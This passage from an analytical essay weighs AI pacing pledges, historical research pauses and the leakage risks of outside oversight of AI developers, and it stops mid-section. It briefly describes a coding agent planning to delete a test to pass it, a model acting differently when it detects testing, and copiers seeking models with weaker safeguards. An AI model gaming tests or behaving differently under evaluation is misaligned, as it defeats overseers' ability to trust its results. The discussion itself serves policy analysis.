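It is also hard to know what would have happened without the promises. Suppose the speed of AI progress would have doubled this autumn, but pacing held the increase to 80%. Observers would see progress speeding up and might conclude that pacing had failed, although it had worked a little. If a chip shortage would have slowed progress anyway, they might wrongly credit pacing for the slowdown.

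Anthropic's delayed training run raises the same problem. Outsiders know the company has moved the run to January, but not whether it had enough chips and data to start in November. Thompson (2026) argues in *Frontier Overhangs* that pacing may be sincere but would also help the leading companies, which need time to deal with the gaps opened by rapid model improvements. An embedded evaluator could partly settle the matter by looking at Anthropic's plans from before it decided on the delay.

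Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Parekh puts the rise in early trading at about 8%. Investors may have thought that a six-week delay would cost little or that rivals would have to slow down too. They may also have welcomed a lower risk of scandal. The rise is weak evidence that Anthropic did not make a large commercial sacrifice, but we can infer little about safety from it.

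Comparing companies that promised to slow down with those that didn't would not show how much the promises slowed the industry either. If Anthropic slows down and a rival speeds up to take its customers, the difference between them will exaggerate the effect on the industry, but if the rival slows down too, the difference will understate it.

### Can a company lead the race and also slow it?

Amodei's strategy for Anthropic has been to build the most capable models while showing that a company can do so responsibly, so that others feel pressure to copy its precautions. He admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic therefore draws other companies into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off because even the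 best current practices are woefully inadequate.

Calvin had made a similar complaint in October. He pointed to Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of compute, its heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and its report that Claude now leads 26% of its AI development tasks. Amodei replied to him that these were ordinary business and predated the call for pacing, and that the pressure on other companies to copy good practices is "hugely more effective" when it comes from a company at the frontier. He also listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as supporting California's SB 53 and putting strict biological safeguards on its models.

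Amodei's best evidence is about recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz accepts that this usually does good. But this evidence supports having a company with high standards that people want to work for, and such a company need not be first. Amodei writes that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. Calvin quotes a less careful comment from Anthropic, "you can't do safety from second place", which Amodei conceded the company could have handled better.

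The disagreement is partly about quantities that nobody has measured. If Anthropic's presence at the frontier brings dangerous AI forward by three months, then on Gan's guess about safety research, Anthropic's example would have to reduce the whole industry's risk by about 23% to make up for the lost time. If its presence brings dangerous AI forward by only two weeks, a 4% reduction would be enough.

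Another defence of leading is that the leader can stop at the critical moment and use its lead to work on safety. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic would probably have less than a month to do so. It grants that the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

The 14-day wait is a new test of Amodei's strategy. OpenAI had echoed his call for guardrails by the time Lotz (2026) wrote *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind also adopt waiting periods, and evaluators confirm that both companies observe them, Amodei will have much better evidence that a leading company can slow the race.

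## What happened when other dual-use research was paused or kept secret?

In 1974 molecular biologists jointly stopped some of their most promising research, though no law or treaty required it. AI companies have so far only discussed doing the same. Influenza researchers paused some of their work in 2012, and the US government stopped funding more of it in 2014. In cryptography, the government relied mainly on secrecy and export controls.

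### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s they learned to put it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. They mostly used *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. Some scientists worried that an altered strain could escape from a laboratory and spread antibiotic resistance, a toxin or cancer.

In July 1974 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to other DNA that copies itself. Their appeal, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated". Time's *Doomsday* found no comparable attempt at self-policing since 1939,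 when a few physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany.

The moratorium lasted seven months. Berg and Singer (1995) say in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists universally observed it. Both were leaders of the effort, and nobody inspected laboratories, so a few secret violations are possible. But a violator would have gained little, because academic scientists get credit for a discovery by publishing it first, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the violation.

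Promises about everyday precautions were easier to break. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, wanted to share some hybrid viruses only with researchers who signed a safety agreement. NIH adopted the idea, but Fredrickson (1991) reports in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that a number of the researchers who signed broke the agreement.

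Berg's group wanted the moratorium to allow time for an international meeting on the risks. In February 1975, 155 people, including 21 journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, according to *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues. On the last morning they voted to resume most of the research, with precautions matched to the risk of each experiment. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson, who had signed the call for a moratorium. Stanley Cohen, another signatory, protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording.

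The scientists were nearly unanimous partly because they feared intervention by outsiders. The evening before, a panel of lawyers had described what might happen in court after a laboratory accident and suggested that even the secretary of labor might end up writing the rules. Fredrickson, who later, as director of NIH, chaired the committee that wrote the rules, says this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves.

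An NIH committee adopted the conference's statement as interim rules the next day, and NIH issued full guidelines in July 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers on exit. It also describes three levels of biological containment, which meant using organisms that would die outside the laboratory. At the middle level, only one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside. The biological containment levels gave scientists a reason to invent safer organisms, and one group had already begun work at Asilomar on a safer virus for carrying DNA.

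The moratorium itself slowed research only a little, because it delayed just two types of experiment. The rules that followed probably slowed it more. One working group at Asilomar put every experiment that copied random pieces of an animal's or plant's DNA into its highest hazard class, which dismayed researchers who would have to compete for scarce high-containment laboratories. NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978, more than a year after experts had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become dangerous. By 1995 scientists had done millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health, and most such work was unregulated.

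The moratorium therefore probably didn't prevent a disaster. Its main benefit was political. Congress passed no restrictive law, and Berg and Singer think officials were willing to relax the rules because scientists had been open about the risks. Public trust took longer to recover, and there were about five years of hearings, lawsuits and angry town meetings. Science for the People, a group of critical scientists, had told the conference that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the technology alone.

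The danger turned out to be small, so Asilomar was never tested as a way of controlling a dangerous technology. That doesn't make the moratorium a mistake, since nobody knew in 1974 how small the danger was.

Coordination was easier than it would be for AI companies. The leading scientists knew one another and could fit in one conference centre. NIH paid for most of the American research and could withdraw its grants from anyone who broke the rules. There was also little money to be made yet. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) says there had been no practical application of the new techniques. Few useful products appeared until the mid-1980s.

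Compliance weakened once a valuable product was in sight. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were competing to clone the gene for insulin, used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified as safe. They were academics and had every reason to know the rules. The moratorium might have been much harder to keep if it had come three years later.

### Influenza research

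In 2011 two teams with US government funding altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, whose editors consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government.

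The board recommended publishing both papers without the details that would help someone misuse them. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes a plan to give the full versions to authorised researchers. But in March 2012, after seeing revised papers, the board voted unanimously to publish one in full and 12 to 6 to publish the other (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). The journals published both within months.

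Secrecy had come too late, because one team had already presented its results at a conference in Malta. The board also had no legal power to stop publication. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* states that there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results over dual-use risk after they had been submitted. Deciding whether to fund an experiment is much easier than hiding its result, and American policy moved toward controlling funding.

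In January 2012, the two lead scientists and 37 colleagues promised to stop this kind of bird flu research for 60 days. They extended the pause and ended it after a year, when they judged that some countries had met the conditions for resuming. A month later, the US government issued a framework for deciding which bird flu experiments to fund. The pause was more limited than the one in 1974 because it bound only the people who signed and covered only one virus.

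The second pause followed a series of accidents at American government laboratories in 2014. Staff shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu strain with a deadly one. None of these accidents involved making a virus more dangerous, but on 17 October the White House stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause lasted three years and two months.

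NIH first identified 18 projects that might be affected, according to ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports that the final number was 21 and that NIH exempted ten of them over the following years. If the other 11 stopped for the whole period, the pause prevented about 35 project-years of research.

Nobody knows how much risk the pause removed. If each project had one chance in 10,000 of starting a pandemic each year, 35 project-years would carry a risk of about 0.35%, which is high for a pandemic. If the chance were one in a million, the risk would be 0.0035%. Both figures assume that the research never happened, but some of it was only postponed. Two of the paused projects won approval in 2018, with changes to make them safer. The lost benefits are just as uncertain, because nobody can say what the paused projects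 would have contributed to vaccines or to spotting dangerous strains.

The review system that replaced the pause considered only four projects in seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of one, and rejected one. But in a survey that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might fall under the policy. Some may have worked at the same institution or misunderstood the definition, but if not, the system missed most of the research it was meant to review.

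People disagreed throughout about what counted as gain-of-function research. NIH decided that neither the pause nor the later review covered a coronavirus project it was funding at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2021 Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research there, and Anthony Fauci, who led NIH's infectious disease institute, denied it. Paul meant any research that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant research that required the later review.

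Some scientists also complained that the rules required them to predict what an experiment would produce, when they were running it to find out. Epstein replies that a safety rule is useless if researchers must finish the experiment before they know whether it applies. AI developers have the same difficulty with capability thresholds, since they cannot be sure before training a model what it will be able to do.

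The US government has since replaced case-by-case review of the most dangerous research with a ban on federal funding, under its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which the White House approved in July. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology as warning that the ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. It also quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, as saying that the policy could be too loose or too strict.

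All these American measures apply only to research that the government pays for. A privately funded influenza laboratory could have continued its work throughout the 2014 pause. Epstein explains that covering private research would take new legislation, or new regulations under an existing law. Since companies pay for most frontier AI development, a pause in government funding would hardly affect it.

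### Cryptography

Until the 1970s, governments did most of the advanced research on codes and kept it secret. When university researchers began to publish their own, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, tried to keep some control over the field. In 1977 one of its employees warned an engineers' society that publishing cryptography papers might break arms export law. The researchers presented their work anyway, and nobody was prosecuted. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, but withdrew it after protests.

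From the early 1980s the NSA relied on a voluntary arrangement in which authors could send it their papers before publication and it could ask for changes. Only some authors took part. Open research continued to grow and often reproduced what governments already knew. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a British government mathematician, discovered a way to send coded messages without first sharing a secret key. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently found the same method in 1977 and published it as RSA. Britain kept Cocks's work secret until 1997, by which time people around the world were using RSA.

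Export controls on encryption lasted longer because companies had products to lose. The United States classed strong encryption as a weapon, so American software companies sold weaker versions of their products abroad. In the 1990s the export version of a web browser typically used a 40-bit key, which has about a trillion possible values. A thousand computers that each tried a million keys a second could test them all in 18 minutes. They would need more than two years to test every 56-bit key, and could not feasibly test every 128-bit key, the length used in the American version. In 1995 a French researcher broke an export key in eight days with spare computers at his institute.

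American export controls on encryption probably helped US intelligence agencies read some foreign messages for a few years, but they also exposed foreign customers to criminals and gave foreign software companies an advantage. Strong encryption spread anyway, because anyone could copy the software and foreign programmers could write their own. In January 2000 the US government dropped most of the controls on ordinary commercial products.

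Some of the damage outlasted the policy. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still supported the old export-grade encryption, and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using it. The United States had changed its rules within months, but it could not remove the weakened software from computers around the world.

### When was secrecy worth it?

In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which scrambles messages using a secret key and a set of fixed tables. IBM designed it with advice from the NSA, and neither explained how the designers had chosen the tables. Critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them.

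The tables in fact made the code stronger. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a method called differential cryptanalysis, which works out a key by comparing how a code scrambles slightly different messages. It broke several other codes but had little practical use against DES. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, revealed that his team had known about the method by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. They kept quiet at the NSA's request, because explaining the tables would have revealed the method.

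This secrecy kept a powerful attack out of public view for about 16 years, while DES users had protection against it. But it also left designers of other codes unaware of the attack, including the makers of FEAL, a Japanese code that the attack broke easily.

The critics were right, though, about the short key the NSA had pressed for. They had warned that a wealthy attacker could build a machine to try every possible key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built such a machine for less than $250,000 and found a DES key in 56 hours. The NSA had strengthened one part of DES and weakened another, and because it did not explain its choices, outsiders could not tell which part was which.

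A second episode involved elliptic-curve codes, which depend on an equation with fixed constants. For a standard published in 2000, the NSA supplied "seeds", arbitrary numbers from which anyone could calculate those constants. The calculation is hard to reverse, so the NSA could not easily have picked weak constants and worked back to a seed. But if it knew of a rare weakness that nobody else did, it could have tried many seeds until one produced constants with that weakness. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) notes that the NSA did not explain where the seeds came from.

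There were good reasons to be suspicious of the NIST elliptic curves. Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the NSA did put a back door in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator. According to an account in Schneier (2023), *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*, Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee associated with the curves' seeds, tried to reconstruct them to show that they were harmless. He believed he had made them from an English phrase, but he could not remember it.

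Solinas had misremembered, and there was no phrase. In October 2026 a team at Anthropic showed that the seeds came from an ordinary random number program started from the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, wrote his own version of the program and got the same seeds. About half of the usable seeds it produces are missing from the standard, and nobody has worked out why. Even so, if the NSA could have chosen any second in those two years and any of the first 16 usable results, it would have had only about a billion options. The most worrying attack cryptographers had proposed would have used about a trillion times as many.

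Valsorda says that most practitioners had trusted the curves anyway, but that years of speculation damaged confidence in sound systems. Unlike the secrecy about DES, this silence appears to have protected nothing. The NSA could have avoided the problem by saving the program and the starting times, or by taking the constants from the digits of pi, as a European group did for the curves it published in 2005.

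Competitors can also exploit suspicion. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes recount in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* that when the US government proposed a signature method developed by the NSA in the early 1990s, supporters of RSA, a rival patented product, claimed that it contained a back door. An AI company that hides its reasons for a safety decision may face similar charges from rivals, even if it has done nothing wrong.

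AI developers have both kinds of secret. If a company explained a new training method, rivals could copy it, much as foreign codebreakers could have learned from an explanation of the DES tables. A record of when and why the company set the pass mark for a safety test would seldom help anyone copy its capabilities. But if staff do not write that record at the time, they may be unable to clear themselves of suspicion later, as Solinas found.

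Secrecy can also be brief. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its models had found a weakness in HAWK, a candidate for a new signature standard. The company coordinated with HAWK's developers before it published, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says*. Brief secrecy works well when the people who can fix a problem are few and easy to reach, but it would work less well for a dangerous ability in an open-weight model, because nobody can update every copy.

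### Which features does frontier AI share?

| | Who had to cooperate | How easily others could detect violations | Commercial pressure | What could be reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A small field, mostly dependent on public grants | Fairly easily, once scientists published | Low at first | The rules, but perhaps not the escape of an organism |
| Influenza | 39 scientists in 2012, then federally funded laboratories | Through grant applications and papers | Low | The rules, but not publication or an outbreak |
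| Cryptography | Researchers and software companies worldwide | Easily for products on sale, hardly at all for copied software | High by the 1990s | The rules, but not publication or the spread of software |
| Frontier AI | A few leading companies, with others months behind | Partly for large training runs, poorly for in-house research | Very high | Access to a private model, but not the release or theft of its weights |

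Frontier AI seems most similar to recombinant DNA research in how few organisations lead it. The heads of the leading companies could meet in one room, and six companies signed Trump's accord. But open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months in some dangerous abilities, so a pause of a year or more at a fixed level of capability would eventually need many more developers to cooperate, as export controls on encryption did.

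Violations of limits on AI are harder to detect than violations were in biology. A molecular biologist who kept a discovery secret lost most of the reward for it, but an AI company can profit for years from the better models a secret method produces. A frontier training run needs many chips, which are easier to find than a test tube or a copied program. This makes it easier to detect violations of limits on training, but helps much less with limits on how a company uses a model it already has.

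AI is under commercial pressure, as cryptography was in the 1990s, when companies spent years fighting the export rules. Unlike those companies, several AI companies are asking for limits themselves, but they want the limits to bind their competitors too. AI also has no equivalent of NIH, which could cut off funding to almost any American biologist who broke the rules. Only a government could put comparable pressure on a company that pays for its own research, and it would need a law to do so.

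The easiest way for biologists to relax a rule was to test weakened bacteria behind airlocks and see whether anything went wrong. AI developers can test a model in a sealed environment too, but the results are less reliable because a capable model may detect that it is being tested, and its next version may behave differently. The evidence for relaxing a rule would therefore go out of date faster than it did for *E. coli*.

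Of the current proposals for pacing AI, Amodei's waiting period is the closest to the 1974 moratorium. It would postpone one risky activity, the use of a new model to build better ones, and let other work continue. But an AI company would have more to gain by secretly breaking the rules, since skipping a 90-day wait could put it weeks ahead of its rivals, whereas a biologist who broke the moratorium would have been too embarrassed to publish the results.

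## What can leak when an AI developer opens itself to oversight?

The NSA protected a single method of attack by staying silent about the DES tables. A frontier developer that lets in an evaluator or inspector must protect four kinds of secret: model weights, algorithmic secrets, knowledge of how to do harm with its models, and strategic information such as how many chips it has.

Model weights are the most valuable thing that can leak, because anyone who copies them has the whole model. Rival states and companies want them, as do criminals, who could train away the model's refusals. A thief still needs chips to run the model, and the weights lose value as better models come out, but the owner can never get every copy back. Oversight seldom requires handing over the weights, because an evaluator can send questions to a model that stays on the developer's computers. Giving out copies is much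 riskier. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of Mistral, a French company, leaked a model that Mistral had shared with the customer.

Algorithmic secrets mostly interest other developers. An evaluator may come across them in training code, in experiment logs or in conversation with staff. If a method cuts the compute needed for a given model by 20%, a rival that learns it can do as much with its existing chips as it could before with 25% more. A leak can't be undone, but the secret is valuable only until others find the method for themselves, as the inventors of RSA did with Cocks's method.

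Criminals, terrorists and hostile states would like to know which requests get past a model's safeguards and which dangerous tasks it can really help with. Evaluators try to find this out, so they have to keep some of their findings secret. A developer can often patch a weak safeguard on a model it still controls, but it can't take back information about how to produce a toxin once that information has leaked.

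Strategic information includes the number of chips a developer has, the locations of its data centres and its training schedules. Rival companies and governments want this information, and an inspector who checks a limit on compute can hardly avoid learning some of it. The location of a data centre is useful to an enemy for as long as the building stands, while a training schedule is nearly worthless after a year.

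### How well do companies guard their weights?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate AI companies' security at about level two or three out of five. On a scale that the research organisation RAND published in 2024, level three should stop criminal gangs and insiders, but stopping even routine operations by the best state hackers takes level four. If the rating is right, a determined government could probably steal a model's weights without waiting for an inspection treaty.

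The size of a model's weights gives them some protection from theft. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight. A thief who could send out only one megabyte a second without setting off an alarm would need more than 11 days to copy it. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing traffic for this reason, but such a limit doesn't protect an algorithmic secret that fits on one page.

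Attackers are also getting faster. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who went from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Others broke into a software supplier and took data from roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Neither case involved model weights. But as with that supplier's customers, a hacker who broke into the computers of an evaluator that works with several AI companies could find secrets from all of them.

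### Copying a model through its answers

Someone can copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights. In distillation, the copier sends a large set of questions and tasks to a stronger model, called the teacher, discards the bad answers, and uses the rest to train its own model, the student. The student predicts each of the teacher's answers piece by piece, and training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's wording more likely. After enough examples, the student handles new questions in much the same way as the teacher. The copier can also have the teacher score the student's answers, then train the student to get higher scores.

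Companies routinely distill their own models into smaller and cheaper ones, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. It objects to covert copying on an industrial scale, usually through fake accounts. OpenAI had been drawing attention to such copying since early 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with MiniMax responsible for 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

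By September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese companies, and the numbers were much larger:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

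Some of the increase since February may come from better detection. The table leaves out SenseTime, which bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax, which had set up a shell company to resell access to American models.

Moonshot and DeepSeek also exposed some of their own users' data when they copied Claude. They silently passed some users' requests to it and kept the answers for training, so Anthropic received surveillance data from cameras outside Chinese military sites and working login details for a Russian government database.

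A joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) goes further than Anthropic, accusing six companies of distillation and calling it the core of their AI strategy. Some of the advisory's dates conflict. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 only that August. DeepSeek may have used the later models for updates. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that even these disclosures don't measure how much China's AI sector owes to distillation.

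Some Chinese companies can buy access. OpenAI and Google confirmed in July that they were selling AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as linked to the Chinese military, but US export rules did not cover their Singapore subsidiaries.

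Distillation can spread dangerous abilities as well as commercial ones. Anthropic found in its research that a distilled model can help with biological or hacking tasks even when the copied exchanges contain little about either, and that the original model's safeguards don't carry over. Strong safeguards at one company may only send copiers elsewhere. Zhipu gave up trying to copy hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model, then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because it thought their safeguards were weaker.

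### Should outsiders see a model's reasoning?

Transparency and leakage conflict most directly over a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. This text can help outsiders catch misbehaviour. For example, a coding agent that plans to delete a test in order to pass it may write down the plan first. The final answer might give no hint of that plan, so the chain of thought can be useful even though it is an incomplete record of what the model computes.

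A model's raw reasoning is also good training material, because it shows a student model the steps as well as the result. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all stopped giving it to users, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026). Raw reasoning can help competitors, and it can also contain private data, reveal how a model decides what to refuse, or spell out harmful information. Anthropic says it withholds Claude's raw reasoning to reduce the risk of unauthorised distillation. According to *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026), OpenAI treats hidden reasoning as something to monitor rather than show to users, while Google's Gemini gives users summaries.

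To find out how much this protects a model, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, used DeepSeek's R1, whose reasoning is public. They trained a small student model on different parts of R1's output and tested it on hard science and mathematics problems:

| Training material | Student's score |
|---|---|
| None | 28.3% |
| Answers only | 21.6% |
| Answers and summaries | 24.0% |
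| Answers and reconstructed reasoning | 36.3% |
| Answers and R1's real reasoning | 43.7% |

Training the student model on answers alone made it worse. Another model learned to reconstruct the reasoning from the answers and summaries, and training on these reconstructions gave the student about half the improvement that the real reasoning did. Hiding the reasoning therefore made copying less effective but didn't prevent it.

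In the same experiment on GPT-5.4 mini, a closed OpenAI model, reconstructed reasoning raised the student's score to 43.7%. R1's own reasoning, which anyone can get, had raised it just as far, so on these problems the copier gained nothing from the closed model that it couldn't have got from an open one. The closed model's output helped a good deal more when Zhang and colleagues had only a much weaker open model to work with, raising the score from 19.7% to 31.6%.

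Other experiments give very different estimates of how much reasoning text matters. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), removing it cut the success rate of students that operate websites from 41.5% to 33.6%. Cutting each passage of reasoning short hurt performance more than removing it. In one comparison in *Compress-Distill* (2026), when the researchers trained a small set of added weights, a student scored 66% with full reasoning and 59% with answers alone. When they retrained the whole model, the scores were 72% and 18%.

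The hidden text may also become less important. *TraceForge* (2026) reports that a student model learned slightly better from synthetic reasoning in its own style than from the teacher's real reasoning, although the answers in the two sets also differed. The most efficient model studied in *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) reasoned so tersely that weaker models could make less use of its reasoning.

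Companies have blocked some ways of directly extracting a model's hidden reasoning. In *RECAST*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried three published extraction methods on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and recovered nothing, though they could still reconstruct reasoning from the model's visible output. Anthropic also looks for suspicious patterns across accounts and can require users to verify their identity.

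A company could instead publish reasoning that people can follow but student models learn less from. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes a way of rewriting the text that reduced a student's score on a mathematics competition from 54.2% to 46.9%, which still leaves the copier with a good student. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, studied defences that alter the reasoning as the model writes it. They found that the usual tests overstate the strength of these defences because the students in them treat all the text alike. Students that concentrated on the most useful examples scored roughly 50% higher than in those tests.

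The US agencies recommend subtly altering the responses sent to suspected copiers. This could harm customers whom the company wrongly suspects. An evaluator who unknowingly received altered text would also be judging something the model hadn't produced.

A company can resolve most of the conflict by giving evaluators the raw reasoning and everyone else a summary. The evaluators would have to keep the reasoning secure, since Zhang and colleagues improved their student model noticeably with only 5,000 exchanges. But Alibaba's campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges in a day, and a company with that much material would probably gain little from an evaluator's files. Customers and independent researchers would still lose out, because they couldn't check a summary against the reasoning behind it.

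### What does an attacker learn from a defender's honesty?

Openness about safeguards might also help attackers. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured the harm from disclosing only whether a developer has defended its model. They studied image classifiers, which an attacker can fool with changes too small for people to notice. An attacker without access to the target works out the changes on a substitute model, or surrogate, and hopes they fool the target too.

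The researchers tested nine attacks across 181 models. Attacks generally worked better when the surrogate and the target were both defended or both undefended. On a standard set of small images, attacks built on undefended surrogates raised the error rate of defended models by 2.5 percentage points on average. Attacks built on a typical defended surrogate raised it by 9 points.

An attacker can usually guess that the target is defended, which weakens the case for secrecy. With one attack on a set of larger images, the error rate was 36.41% when the defender announced that its model was defended, and 36.07% when it kept its choice secret and used an undefended model about a fifth of the time to keep the attacker guessing. Across 18 combinations of attack and image set, disclosure made no difference to the error rate in seven and raised it by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points in the other 11.

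Explaining how a language model's safeguard works would help an attacker much more than disclosing that it exists. A company probably gains very little security by refusing to say even whether it has one.

### Safety research with a rival

Rival states that work together on AI safety could reveal secrets to each other even without inspections. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four dangers in such work. Joint research might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help one side catch up, expose other national secrets, or let a participant plant a hidden flaw in shared tools.

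They judge that rivals can work together more safely on verification methods and common protocols than on evaluations and shared infrastructure. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Evaluations are more sensitive because testers try to get the best performance from a model, and the techniques they use can also improve the model in ordinary use. Telling models to "think step by step" was once such a technique. A joint study of whether AI could attack a country's computer networks might also require that country to explain to its rival how the networks work.

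A participant in verification research could build a secret way to fake compliance into the tools. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing them in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. They also give an encouraging precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details of the weapons. AI safety methods are often harder to separate from the product. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, can make it both safer and more capable.

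### How much risk does oversight add?

A company that refuses all oversight still leaks information. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messages early the previous year and taken details of its technology. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI trade secrets. Even staff who steal nothing take what they remember to their next employer. Companies also publish their methods, as DeepSeek did when it described how it trained R1.

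Policymakers need to know how much oversight adds to the existing risk of a leak. Suppose a rival already has a 40% chance of learning a secret this year, and oversight gives it an independent 5% chance. The total rises to 43%, an increase of three percentage points. If the company guards the secret so well that the rival's original chance is only 2%, oversight adds 4.9 points. Oversight could also reduce the total. If evaluators found security flaws, and fixing them cut the rival's original chance from 40% to 35%, the total would be about 38%, including the risk from oversight.

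Nobody has measured how likely oversight is to leak each kind of secret, but the chances must differ greatly. Oversight adds almost nothing to the leakage of abilities that any customer can copy by distillation. It should add little risk of leaking model weights if evaluators never receive a copy. The added risk to algorithmic secrets depends largely on how many people already know them. If 1,000 employees know a method, telling ten evaluators increases the number of people who could reveal it by 1%. However, an evaluator who works with two competitors might accidentally carry ideas between them.

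Oversight probably increases the risk of leaks most for information about unpatched weaknesses in safeguards, the results of dangerous-capability tests, and the locations of chips. Customers can't buy this information and few employees need all of it, but evaluators or inspectors may have to collect it in one place.

These comparisons assume that the inspector is trying to keep the secrets. If the inspector works for the rival, the rival learns everything the inspector sees. For a secret that the rival had a 40% chance of learning anyway, inspection raises that chance to 100%, an increase of 60 percentage points instead of three.

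## Does knowing a rival's progress make a race safer?

Learning how capable a rival's models are can change how a developer behaves, even if the developer learns nothing about how the rival built them. A developer that finds it is far ahead can be careful without losing its lead, but if it finds a rival close behind, it may cut corners on safety to stay ahead.

### Close rivals and distant ones

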